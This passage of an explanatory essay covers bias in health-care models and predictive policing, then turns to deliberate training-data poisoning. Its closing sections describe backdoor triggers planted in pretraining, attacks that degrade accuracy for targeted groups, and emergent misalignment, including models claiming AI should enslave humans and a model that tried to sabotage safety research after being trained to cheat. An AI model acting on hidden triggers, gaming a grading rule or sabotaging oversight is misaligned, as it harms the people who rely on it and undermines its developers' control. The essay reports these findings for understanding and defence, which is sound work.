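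The labels were accurate records of spending, and became biased only when the hospital used them to measure need. Police forecasts that use arrests to measure crime have a similar problem. The fixes that developers tried on hiring data, such as hiding group membership or reweighting examples, would still leave the model predicting spending rather than need. Obermeyer and colleagues argue that choosing the label may be the most important decision in building a model.

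### Whose choice the target is

Cost is the right thing to predict for some purposes. An insurer that sets premiums or puts money aside for next year's claims needs an accurate forecast of spending, and this model provided one.

The reply is weaker when the same score decides who gets a nurse. Care management saves money mainly by preventing sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, but it increases spending on primary care and help at home. An organisation that cared only about savings should therefore predict avoidable cost. In the experiment, that change alone raised the Black share from 14.1% to 21.0%, more than half of the way to the share under the model that predicted illness. Much of the disparity therefore came from predicting total cost, which did not serve the financial purpose very well either.

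The remaining difference, between 21.0% and 26.7%, involves a choice of values, because the model trained on avoidable cost identifies more preventable spending while the one trained on illness identifies more sick people. Measuring illness also involves debatable judgements. The measure counts every chronic condition equally and includes only diagnosed conditions, so it may understate the needs of people who see doctors less often. Black patients in this study made fewer outpatient visits than white patients (4.31 a year against 4.94), despite being sicker.

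A software company has no obvious right to settle these questions for a hospital's patients, particularly when it says its product is meant to find people with complex health needs. The hospital has a better claim because it runs the programme and is responsible for the care, but it can choose only if it knows what the model predicts. In *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care*, Runquist (2026) argues that the leaders who buy these tools have the most direct power over whether the tools widen disparities, and should demand transparency from vendors. Runquist provides sample contract clauses and a checklist for auditing a tool before purchase. Meanwhile, federal requirements are getting lighter. Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* that in October 2026 the office that certifies health software removed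 14 of its 60 criteria and revised another seven.

### A formula that included race

Unlike the cost model, which excluded race, standard formulas for kidney function included it for more than two decades. Kidneys remove creatinine, a waste product of muscle, from the blood, so a high level suggests that they are filtering poorly. Doctors enter the level into a formula, along with age and sex, to estimate the filtration rate. In the studies behind the formulas, Black participants had higher measured filtration on average than other people with the same creatinine, age and sex. The developers therefore multiplied the estimate for Black patients by about 1.2 in a 1999 formula and by 1.159 in its 2009 successor. The usual explanation was that Black people have more muscle on average, but the evidence for this was weak.

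A higher estimate makes a patient look healthier. In the United States, an adult who is not on dialysis can start to build up waiting time for a kidney transplant when the estimate falls to 20. Suppose a Black patient and a non-Black patient were the same age and sex and had the same creatinine. If the 2009 formula gave the non-Black patient an estimate of 18, it gave the Black patient 18 × 1.159, or 20.9, so only the non-Black patient could start to build up waiting time.

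In September 2021 a task force of two American kidney organisations recommended a formula for estimating kidney filtration that leaves out race. Critics of the earlier formula had argued that race is a social category and a poor guide to any one person's muscle mass, and that the race multiplier delayed care for Black patients, who already have more kidney failure. *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (Inker et al., 2021) tested the replacement on 4,050 people. The 2009 formula had overestimated filtration by a median of 3.7 units in Black participants and 0.5 in the others. The new one underestimated it by 3.6 in Black participants and overestimated it by 3.9 in the others.

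By this measure, removing race widened the difference between the groups' errors from 3.2 units to 7.5. The typical error for Black patients stayed about the same size but changed direction, so they now tend to look slightly sicker than they are. That brings earlier referral and access to the transplant list, but it can also lead a doctor to lower the dose of a drug that the kidneys clear, or to withhold it. Which error is worse depends on the decision and can't be settled by testing accuracy. A better measurement helps with both kinds of error. When Inker and colleagues added cystatin C, another substance in the blood, the estimates became more accurate and the difference between the groups shrank.

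Since January 2023, the US transplant network has required hospitals to identify Black candidates whom the old formulas had delayed and to credit them with the lost waiting time. By mid-March 2024, more than 14,300 people had received an average credit of two years, Neergaard (2024) reported for the Associated Press in *A biased test kept thousands of Black people from getting a kidney transplant*. The figure shows how often the multiplier had affected access to treatment, but not how many people lived longer because of the correction.

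Race terms can also make patients' prospects look worse. Were and colleagues (2025) report that a calculator estimating the chance of a vaginal birth after an earlier caesarean gave lower figures to Black and Hispanic women, which discouraged them from attempting labour and made another caesarean more likely. Many such findings have led to calls to remove race from medical models. Runquist instead proposes criteria for deciding when to keep race or ancestry, which seems sensible given the kidney results.

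### Language models and a patient's stated group

When a doctor asks a large language model for advice, the patient's notes may mention race, income or housing, and these details may affect the advice even though the doctor has not chosen a race term. *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (Omar and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, half of them real. Each case had 32 versions with the same clinical details, one with no social description and 31 that assigned the patient to different groups. The models produced over 1.7 million answers.

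Models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often as doctors considered necessary. They recommended advanced scans such as CT and MRI more often for patients described as having high incomes. The bias therefore sometimes meant more care, which can also do harm when the procedures or psychiatric referrals are unnecessary.

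Newer models may do better. The audit by Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant bias in hiring or medical triage. It is hard to compare directly with the study by Omar and colleagues, who stated the patient's group outright, included income and housing, and asked for several kinds of clinical advice.

### The American rule on clinical tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law of 2010, forbids discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 regulation from the Department of Health and Human Services applies this explicitly to "patient care decision support tools". According to *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), published in the official online code, eCFR, the term covers automated and non-automated tools that support clinical decisions, so it includes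 printed formulas as well as neural networks. *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools*, a guide from the law firm McDermott, adds that the term includes tools for assessing health or determining eligibility but excludes those for scheduling, staffing and automated medical coding.

The regulation has a general ban on discriminating through such tools, which AGORA's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* reproduces. Two more specific duties took effect on 1 May 2025. Hospitals and other covered organisations must make reasonable efforts to identify tools with "input variables or factors that measure race, color, national origin, sex, age, or disability", and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool they identify (text reprinted by CustomsMobile, 2024).

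These duties fit the kidney formulas well because the race term is a visible input. They cover the cost model only because it happened to use age and sex, though not race. A hospital would therefore have to identify it and then consider the risk of discrimination. A version with no demographic inputs could produce much the same racial gap without triggering either duty. The general ban would still apply, but neither specific duty requires a hospital to ask what a model predicts.

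The provisions on clinical tools remain in force. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 regulation that extended the definition of sex discrimination to include gender identity. According to the official notice of the ruling in the Federal Register (2026), the section on decision tools is not among the affected provisions, and the rest of the regulation stands.

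It is less certain how far the regulation covers unintended racial effects. Section 1557 borrows its ban on race discrimination from Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers organisations that receive federal funds. In July 2026 HHS ended disparate-impact liability under its Title VI rules, arguing that the statute forbids only intentional discrimination. The department will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intent. LeadingAge, an association of care providers for older people, notes that the change applies only to Title VI, and that individuals already could not sue over disparate impact under that law.

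Intent would probably decide a legal case over the cost model. The disparity was large and easy to demonstrate, but the manufacturer had followed standard industry practice, and Obermeyer and colleagues describe the bias as inadvertent. HHS still enforces both laws. In September 2026 it announced that it had found violations of Title VI and Section 1557 at Duke University's medical school, in a case about admissions (HHS 2026).

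## Police forecasts built on police records

Place-based forecasting software predicts where crime is likely to happen so that police can patrol there. It uses crimes recorded by police as a proxy for crimes committed, just as the hospital model used cost as a proxy for need. Police also record crimes they find on patrol, so a forecast can change the data used for the next one. Researchers call this a feedback loop.

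PredPol, one of the largest American vendors, used only the type, place and time of past crimes. Its method came from the study of earthquakes. A burglary raises the risk of another one nearby for a while, much as an earthquake raises the risk of aftershocks. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give the predicted crime rate in area *r* at time *t* as

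λᵣ(t) = μᵣ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

where μᵣ is the area's usual rate and the sum runs over its past recorded crimes, at times tᵢ. Each of these sets off θ further crimes on average, and a larger ω makes the effect fade faster. In a trial in Los Angeles, officers received a daily map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. According to Motherboard's *Minority Retort*, 38% of police departments in a 2014 survey said they already used predictive software.

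### Drug crime in Oakland

A forecast built on police records counts a crime only if the police learn of it and record it. Victims or witnesses report about 80% of the crimes that come to police attention, and officers at the scene report about 6%, according to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024). These shares vary by offence. Burglary victims may need a police report to claim insurance. People rarely report drug possession, so police mostly find it where they look for it.

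Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, compared police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, with an estimate of drug use from non-police data. They combined an artificial population that matched the city's residents with a 2011 national health survey to estimate how many drug users lived in each square of a grid. The estimated rate of drug use was roughly the same across the city, but drug arrests were about 200 times as common in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, two largely poor and non-white areas, as elsewhere.

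They then ran PredPol's published algorithm, whose inputs did not include race, on the police records for every day of 2011. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was similar in all the groups.

The comparison has weaknesses, since national survey figures would miss an unusual concentration of drug use in one part of Oakland, and the estimate places users where they live, which may not be where they buy or take drugs. Lum replied to critics in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that about 65% of the recorded incidents concerned possession and that most drug use happens indoors. Street dealing may well be more concentrated than drug use, and patrols can see it more easily, but it would have to be extremely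 concentrated to explain a 200-fold difference.

Critics also objected that PredPol did not forecast drug crime. Lum answered that the argument applies to any model trained on records that cover some areas better than others. In a further simulation, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the records. The algorithm increasingly predicted that most crime would occur in the targeted squares. This result depends on the assumed 20% increase, but not on where people in Oakland actually use drugs.

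### The urn model

Ensign and colleagues worked out where such a loop leads by modelling it as an urn of coloured balls. Each ball represents a past crime record, red for area A and black for area B. Every day an officer draws a ball, patrols the area of that colour and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour. Any crime in the other area goes unrecorded that day.

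Suppose the two areas have equal crime, and an officer finds a crime on 10% of patrol days in either, but the urn starts with 60 red balls for A and 40 black balls for B. Of the next 1,000 patrol days, about 600 go to A and 400 to B, which adds about 60 red balls and 40 black ones. The records now stand at 120 to 80, so A's share is still 60%. If A's share is *p* and the crime rate in both areas is λ, red and black balls are added in the ratio λp to λ(1 − p), and λ cancels out. A's expected share therefore stays at 60% however long the patrols continue.

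Any single run can drift away from 60%. Its long-run share is a random draw from the Beta(60, 40) distribution, which averages 60%, and about 95% of runs settle between 50% and 70%. If the urn started with only 6 balls to 4, the average would be the same, but in about a quarter of runs most patrols would eventually go to B. The outcome depends on the first records and on luck, not on the true crime rates.

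When police assign patrols in proportion to recorded crime, a difference in crime rates between two areas eventually sends nearly all patrols to the area with more crime. Suppose an officer finds crime on 10% of days in area A and 11% of days in area B. With patrols split 600 to 400, A yields 60 new records and B yields 44. B's share of the new records is 42%, slightly more than its existing 40%, so its share of patrols rises. This continues until B's share of patrols approaches 100%, although B has only 52% of the crime.

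When the crime rates are this close, the drift is very slow. By a rough calculation, B would need thousands of recorded crimes to catch up with A. But PredPol gives less weight to old crimes, so each new record counts for more and the drift speeds up. Ensign and colleagues simulated an urn that loses 1% of its balls each day, using figures for the two Oakland areas with the most drug records. Based on estimated drug use, the busier area should have received 56.7% of patrols, but by the end of the 1,000-day simulation it was receiving all of them.

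### Discarding some of the records

The proposed correction is to throw away records from an area in proportion to how often police go there. If A gets 60% of the patrols, the department discards 60% of the crimes that officers find in A and 40% of those they find in B. In the example with equal crime, 24 of A's 60 new records survive and so do 24 of B's 40, so the shares move towards 50%. In general, the surviving records arrive in the ratio

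p × λ(A) × (1 − p) to (1 − p) × λ(B) × p

which is simply λ(A) to λ(B). A department could apply the correction without touching the forecasting software, because it changes only the input. When Ensign and colleagues filtered the input to PredPol in this way in simulations of one year, its predictions fluctuated around the correct share, though they remained noisy.

The correction assumes that a day's patrol finds crime in proportion to the amount of crime in the area. If officers stop more people in A than in B, they will find more offences per day there, and discarding records according to patrol days will not remove the difference. The correction also cannot supply information about an area that patrols never visit, just as reweighting could not help the invented employer whose panel had rejected every qualified applicant from one district. Ensign and colleagues also make a normative judgement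 when they assume that an area's share of patrols should match its share of crime. Some residents might prefer fewer patrols and more help of other kinds.

### Crimes that victims report

PredPol's developers had a good reply to much of this. The company said it left out drug offences and traffic citations and relied mainly on crimes reported by victims, which can enter the records regardless of where police patrol.

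The urn model partly supports them. If residents of two areas with equal crime report it equally well, their reports gradually bring each area's share of patrols back to 50%, whatever the starting records. When crime differs, some error remains. Ensign and colleagues also simulated the two Oakland areas with residents' reports and officers' discoveries weighted equally. By their formula, the higher-crime area receives about 60% of patrols in the long run, when the correct share is 56.7%. That error is far smaller than sending every patrol to one area, but the calculation assumes that reports match the true crime rate.

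Victims often don't report crimes to the police. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, cite a US survey in which victims had reported 63% of robberies and 38% of simple assaults. Differences in reporting rates between neighbourhoods can bias a forecast, but national surveys rarely show them. Akpinar and colleagues used a survey of about 10,000 people in Bogotá, Colombia, that gave both crime and reporting rates for each of the city's 19 urban districts. They simulated crimes to match the survey, deleted the ones that victims would not have reported, and trained a model similar to PredPol's on the rest. Predicted hotspots moved from districts with high crime and low reporting to districts with more reporting, some of which had only medium crime. A simpler model based on moving averages had the same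 problem. The simulation included no patrols, so the bias arose without a feedback loop.

It is harder to say which American neighbourhoods lose out. Akpinar and colleagues cite a study in which victims reported 44% of assaults by Black people on Black people, compared with 25–33% for other racial combinations, although poor relations with the police might be expected to reduce reporting in Black areas. They also note that neighbourhood poverty has no consistent link with reporting. However, *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) cites evidence that people report more when they regard the police as just and legitimate. Harsh policing could therefore reduce reports from an area, which would move the forecasts elsewhere and leave the area's crime victims with less protection.

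Developers can look for suspicious gaps in the records. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) describes a method that compares each area's reporting profile with those of similar areas. An unusual profile is a reason to investigate, but according to the paper, it does not show how much crime is missing from the records. All the profiles come from the same crime records, so the method could miss a fault that they share.

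### Falsified and unlawful records

Even an accurate report from a victim has to be recorded by the police. *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019) describes New York commanders who went to crime scenes to persuade victims not to file complaints, so that serious crime would appear to fall. Other officers there planted drugs on innocent people to meet arrest quotas. In Los Angeles, police recorded about 14,000 serious assaults as minor offences between 2005 and 2012. A forecasting model trained on these records would learn from the false entries, even though the officers, unlike an attacker who corrupts training data on purpose, were not trying to mislead it.

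Richardson and colleagues identified 13 American jurisdictions that had used or developed forecasting tools while government investigators or courts were dealing with corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal policing. In nine of them, records from the period of misconduct were available to the forecasting systems; the evidence on the other four was inconclusive. Police departments and vendors disclosed so little that the researchers usually could not establish which records a system had used, let alone how wrong its forecasts were. Their finding therefore concerns the risk that these records distorted forecasts. For instance, they found no evidence on whether the misrecorded Los Angeles assaults ever reached PredPol, and the city's trial used the software to forecast only burglary and vehicle crime.

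The link was clearest in Chicago, where the police gave risk scores to people instead of places, somewhat as courts do with defendants. The city's Strategic Subject List drew heavily on arrest records from a department that federal investigators had found to be using unconstitutional force, disproportionately against Black and Latino residents. The data made public in 2017 covered 398,684 people. More than a third had never been arrested or been a victim of crime, and almost 70% of that group had a high risk score.

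*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Jeffrey Brantingham, a co-founder of PredPol, removed or added between 2% and 20% of the crimes in a dataset. Adding 10% noticeably changed the model's estimates, but removing crimes did so only when many were removed. A modest number of false records may therefore do little harm to the forecast for a whole city, though they could still matter a great deal in a precinct where officers made most of them.

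### The Los Angeles trial

Field evidence is needed to show whether a loop that is possible in simulations actually happens. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) used a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received either a map drawn by the algorithm or one drawn by the division's own crime analyst, chosen at random, and did not know which they had. Brantingham and Mohler were co-founders and directors of PredPol.

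The racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between algorithm days and comparison days, either across the divisions (p = 0.70) or inside the mapped boxes (p = 0.40). Total arrests in each division were the same or slightly lower on algorithm days. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on those days, but the algorithm's boxes also had more crime. The table shows arrests in the boxes as a percentage of the crimes reported there.

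| Division | Analyst's boxes | Algorithm's boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 14.9% | 8.5% |
| North Hollywood | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Southwest | 10.3% | 10.7% |

Only the difference in Foothill was statistically significant, and there the algorithm's boxes had fewer arrests per crime.

This is good evidence that replacing the analysts' maps with PredPol's did not immediately change who was arrested. It can't show that either map was fair, because analysts also work from police data. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the arrests were biased to begin with. They also counted only arrests, which make up about 1.6% of the department's contacts with the public, so they could have missed an increase in stops and searches, though they thought this unlikely.

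The trial was also poorly suited to detecting a feedback loop. The two kinds of day alternated at random in the same divisions, so a gradual distortion of the records would have affected both. But there may not have been much of a loop to detect, because the software forecast burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, which victims usually report themselves. A trial in Pittsburgh, which used other forecasting models, also suggests that patrols don't always produce many records. According to Akpinar and colleagues, its 20,000 hotspot patrols led to only four arrests, while serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hotspots and 24% in chronic ones. However, a trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no statistically significant reduction in crime.

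Without forecasting software, many police forces would use maps of past crime to decide where to patrol. Semsar and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simulation of Baltimore. Over 300 days, PredPol was on average both fairer and more accurate than traditional hotspot maps, which also had feedback problems. But PredPol's bias grew faster, so it might do worse over a longer period. When trained on all recorded crime from 2018 and 2019, PredPol and one of the traditional methods tended to send more officers to white neighbourhoods, the opposite of the Oakland result. The direction of the bias evidently depends on the city and on which crimes its records include. Semsar and colleagues recommend testing a system on local data before police use it.

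### Forecasting in 2025 and 2026

Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020, and the company has since closed. Oakland had already decided against the software, and Motherboard reported that two nearby cities, Richmond and Milpitas, had cancelled their contracts. Police forecasting has continued, though. Semsar and colleagues write that Baltimore's police have used predictive models since about 2018. In July 2026, *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, from the think tank R Street Institute, described place-based forecasting, when police use it openly and with discipline, as a natural extension of hotspot policing, which has strong evidence behind it. It called results from other uses more mixed and recommended checking that the tools work.

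Some American agencies now use much wider sources of data to make predictions about people. Techdirt's *predictive policing* page quoted a September 2026 investigation by 404 Media, which found that Border Patrol units were analysing Americans' financial activity and passing the results to local police. The police then pulled over drivers whom nobody suspected of a specific crime.

The UK government is paying for more place-based forecasting. Its *AI to help police catch criminals before they strike*, published in August 2025, announced a real-time crime map of England and Wales, due to be running by 2030. The government set aside an initial £4 million for prototypes, due by April 2026. The map is to combine data from police, councils and social services, including criminal records, the locations of past incidents and the behaviour of known offenders. Biometric Update's *UK Home Office explores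 policing with AI* reported a suggestion that police could use prediction to identify the country's 1,000 most dangerous men. In June 2026 the police opened a national centre for artificial intelligence with £75 million over three years, according to *Launch of PoliceAI* (2026).

Police in England and Wales already use a simpler map. In April 2026 the UK government said that the Home Office had given them technology that locates knife crime hotspots to within 0.1 square kilometres. The government is spending more than £26 million on extra policing by 27 forces, whose areas account for 90% of knife crime in England and Wales. The hotspots will get more patrols, cameras, live facial recognition and knife-detecting arches. These measures may prevent stabbings, but police will also find people carrying knives who would have gone unnoticed elsewhere. If the next map includes those possession offences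 along with reported attacks, the same streets will look more dangerous partly because police searched them. Leaving out offences that police discover themselves would avoid this, though the map would still miss attacks that victims never report.

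## Training data corrupted on purpose

In March 2016 Microsoft launched Tay, a Twitter chatbot aimed at people aged 18 to 24. The company told visitors to Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Within a day Tay was posting racist messages and denying the Holocaust, according to the BBC's *Tay*. Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)* says Microsoft suspended the account within 16 hours of launch, after more than 96,000 tweets.

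Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, apologised and blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people". The company had filtered Tay's output and tested the chatbot with a small group of users. The Next Web (2016) noted that Microsoft did not say what vulnerability the attackers had found. PCWorld reported that many outsiders believed users had typed "repeat after me" and that Tay had repeated the phrase and added it to its vocabulary.

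Only the second half of that theory would be data poisoning, which means placing false or crafted examples in training data to change a model's behaviour. A chatbot that repeats a phrase on request hasn't learned anything. In a more recent case, a Reddit group with 46,000 followers plants falsehoods for AI systems to pick up, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026). DuckDuckGo's AI search summary once reported that Donald Trump had died of rabies, but this does not show that any model learned the claim in training, because the summary may have repeated a page found during the search.

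### A fixed number of documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, ran an experiment in which they knew exactly which documents were false. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they pretrained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Pretraining is the long first stage of training, before post-training. They trained each model on about 20 tokens, or word fragments, per parameter, so larger models received more text.

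The researchers planted 100, 250 or 500 documents at random places in this text. The documents linked a trigger phrase to gibberish to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the trigger does. They trained 72 models in total, including repeat runs and some models trained on half or double the usual amount of text. They gave each model 300 test passages, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity of its continuations, meaning how unpredictable they were. The text was already visibly degraded when perplexity rose by 50.

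With 250 or 500 planted documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size tested, but the attack failed with 100. The amount of clean training text made almost no difference, although the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much as the smallest.

Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, for example 0.1%. The table compares that assumption with the new result, using the planted documents' average length of 1,680 tokens.

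| Model size (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | 250 documents as a share of the text | Documents needed to make up 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

When an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned documents, the attackers' task stays the same as models grow, while developers have more text to check. If it needed a fixed percentage of the training data instead, larger models would be harder to poison. The 250 documents make up about one part in 620,000 of the largest model's data.

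Ordinary label errors usually do less harm than this because many correct examples contradict them. Presumably nothing contradicted the planted documents, since the trigger phrase appeared nowhere else.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their percentage of the data in fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. In these experiments, the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Souly and colleagues increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000, with little effect on the attack.

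Gibberish is convenient to test because researchers can measure it without any further training, but it is fairly harmless. Anthropic says in its account of the work that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive realistic post-training. In a related experiment with a trigger that switched a model from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

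Anthropic also argues that defenders keep some advantage, because an attacker has to choose the false documents first and the developer can inspect the data and the model afterwards. Getting any text into a developer's dataset was already harder for attackers than producing enough documents.

A later study suggests that post-training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. In 2026, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported on experiments by researchers at Berkeley, the University of Illinois and Anthropic (*AI模型越大越容易被投毒？*, "Are larger AI models easier to poison?"). The researchers poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text of models with up to 4 billion parameters, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. Larger models were more susceptible, and the largest agent still produced the attacker's command for 92.7% of prompts containing the trigger.

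The researchers tried each prompt 32 times and counted it as a success if any attempt worked. If all prompts were equally vulnerable, a success rate of only about 8% per attempt would produce that percentage. The study also corrupted a fixed percentage of the training data, so it doesn't show whether the effect of 250 documents would have survived the same treatment.

### Errors aimed at one group

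An attacker can also make a classifier worse for one group of people without using a trigger. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) added mislabelled records to the Adult income data. When the records resembled Black women who had finished high school, the model's accuracy for that group fell from 91.4% to 76.7%. There were two false records for every member of the group, though few compared with the whole dataset. In related attacks on the same data, accuracy for everyone outside the targeted group fell by an average of only 1.4 percentage points.

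An overall score hides such damage because it weights each group by its size. If a group makes up a share *s* of the test set, then

change in overall accuracy = s × (change for the group) + (1 − s) × (change for everyone else)

If the group makes up 1% of the test set and nobody else is affected, a 14.7-point fall in the group's accuracy lowers overall accuracy by about 0.15 points. Retraining the same model from a different random start can change overall accuracy by as much.

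A model does not need a column for race or age to be vulnerable. Jagielski and colleagues also attacked a network that guessed gender from photographs of faces. Its accuracy for Latino and Middle Eastern people over 60 fell from 100% to 60%, although it received only pixels. (The round figures suggest that the test set contained few such faces.)

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024) took a set of 26,684 chest X-rays and changed labels from pneumonia to "no finding" for one sex or age group at a time. A network trained on the altered labels missed more pneumonia in that group. The damage usually carried over to X-rays from two other collections, so it was not specific to the original images. Kulkarni and colleagues call these attacks undetectable and write that overall performance did not suffer. This can be true when the group is small, but a model that missed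 most pneumonia in women would have a noticeably higher false negative rate overall. Their main measure is the difference between the group's false negative rate and the overall rate, and that difference can grow while both rates rise.

Scoring each group separately would expose much of this. Chan and Tong (2025) developed a stronger attack of this kind in *Adversarial Bias* and warn that it may go unnoticed if nobody monitors the targeted group. But medical image collections often lack the demographic details that such monitoring requires. The developer also needs test labels that the attacker has not altered. Kulkarni and colleagues could see the damage because they left their test labels correct. Checking by race and sex is not always enough, because Jagielski and colleagues usually did the most harm to clusters of similar records that match no familiar category.

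Automatic defences gave uneven protection. One defence, which discards examples the model fits badly, removed all the damage to one group in the face data and none of the damage to another. Jagielski and colleagues also proved that, for models that decide separately for each subgroup, no purely algorithmic defence can stop every such attack. They suggest that carefully annotated validation data might help, if the developer knows which groups to include. Some groups are easier to harm than others, which *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) confirmed with stronger attacks on the Adult data.

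### Narrow data with broad effects

Bad data on one subject can also change a language model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports that models fine-tuned to write computer code with security flaws behaved badly in conversations that had nothing to do with code, for example by claiming that AI should enslave humans. The researchers first reported this in February 2025 as "emergent misalignment", where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intended. According to the original abstract, quoted by Willison (2025), the models also gave malicious advice and acted deceptively, and the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and one of the Qwen models.

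*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that matched control datasets did not have this effect, so the content of the code seems to matter. It also describes work that traced the behaviour to a "toxic persona", a pattern of activity inside the models that made bad answers more likely. Owain Evans, one of Betley's co-authors, gave a similar explanation in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. On this account, a model trained to write harmful code becomes more like the sort of character who would write it. Evans also described a model that tried to sabotage safety research after Anthropic had trained it to cheat on coding tasks.

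In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the damage varied across test questions. A developer who tests only a few questions could therefore miss it. The paper also found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could help predict which answers would go wrong.

### When clean data makes poison stronger

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases where adding clean data made the effect of poisoned data much stronger instead of diluting it. In one experiment, they told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. A second copy of the model, trained on these lists, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the copy answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael, and still answered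 everyone else in English.

They found the same pattern with other kinds of data.

| Poisoned examples | Behaviour measured, with the trigger present | Poisoned data alone | With clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Obsolete bird names | Answers as if from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Answers that game a grading rule | Misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
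| Mislabelled images of digits | Other digits misread as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

In the experiment on gaming a grading rule, the total stayed at 970 examples, so the mixed set had only a fifth as many poisoned examples, yet it produced more misalignment. An untrained model gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time.

The proposed explanation is that, in the poisoned data alone, the trigger and the task always occur together. The model can't tell which of them goes with the unwanted behaviour, and attributes it mostly to the task. In ordinary conversation the task is absent, so the behaviour doesn't appear. Clean examples of the same task without the trigger rule the task out and leave the trigger as the explanation. For clean data that closely match the poisoned data, Clarke and colleagues estimate the share of the behaviour that the model picks up as

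L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + n))

where *p* is the number of poisoned examples and *n* the number of clean ones, while *a* and *c* describe how strongly training resists blaming the task and the trigger. With their illustrative values of 50 for *a* and 1,500 for *c*, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give 3%, and adding 100,000 clean ones gives 76%. That is close to the German result, but they chose the values for illustration, so the match is weak evidence. The formula also doesn't explain why a large enough number of poisoned examples sometimes worked without clean data.

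Apart from the digit classifier, the experiments used two small language models and data built for the purpose. Souly and colleagues, working mostly on pretraining, found that clean data made little difference in either direction. Even so, a developer who screens or tests a suspicious dataset alone may wrongly conclude that it is harmless, because the effect can appear only after the dataset is mixed with other data.

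### Attacks and inherited bias

A false label has the same effect on a model no matter who wrote it. Ceccon and colleagues marked high-earning women as low earners to study inherited bias, and Kulkarni and colleagues marked X-rays with pneumonia as healthy to study an attack, but both changed the data in much the same way. The falsified police records fall somewhere in between, because the falsification was deliberate but not aimed at any model.

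Intent matters more for deciding who is responsible. An attacker wants the model to fail, whereas the selectors at St George's were only choosing students. But an attack doesn't excuse the developer. Microsoft had connected Tay to the public, and Lee said the company took full responsibility for failing to foresee what happened to the chatbot. Emergent misalignment can occur without an attacker, because a company could fine-tune a model on flawed code without knowing about the flaws.

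In principle, a deliberate attack is easier to trace than bias from prejudiced decisions. A developer who finds all the planted documents can delete them, retrain the model and compare the results. Nobody can do that with a prejudiced admissions panel's data, because there is no record of the decisions a fair panel would have made. But false labels can look like ordinary mistakes or a familiar inequality. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* describes a hypothetical insider who adds 250 poisoned images to a million, so that a hospital's model misses early lung cancers in certain groups. In this scenario, the errors look like known disparities in health care, and nobody investigates for years.

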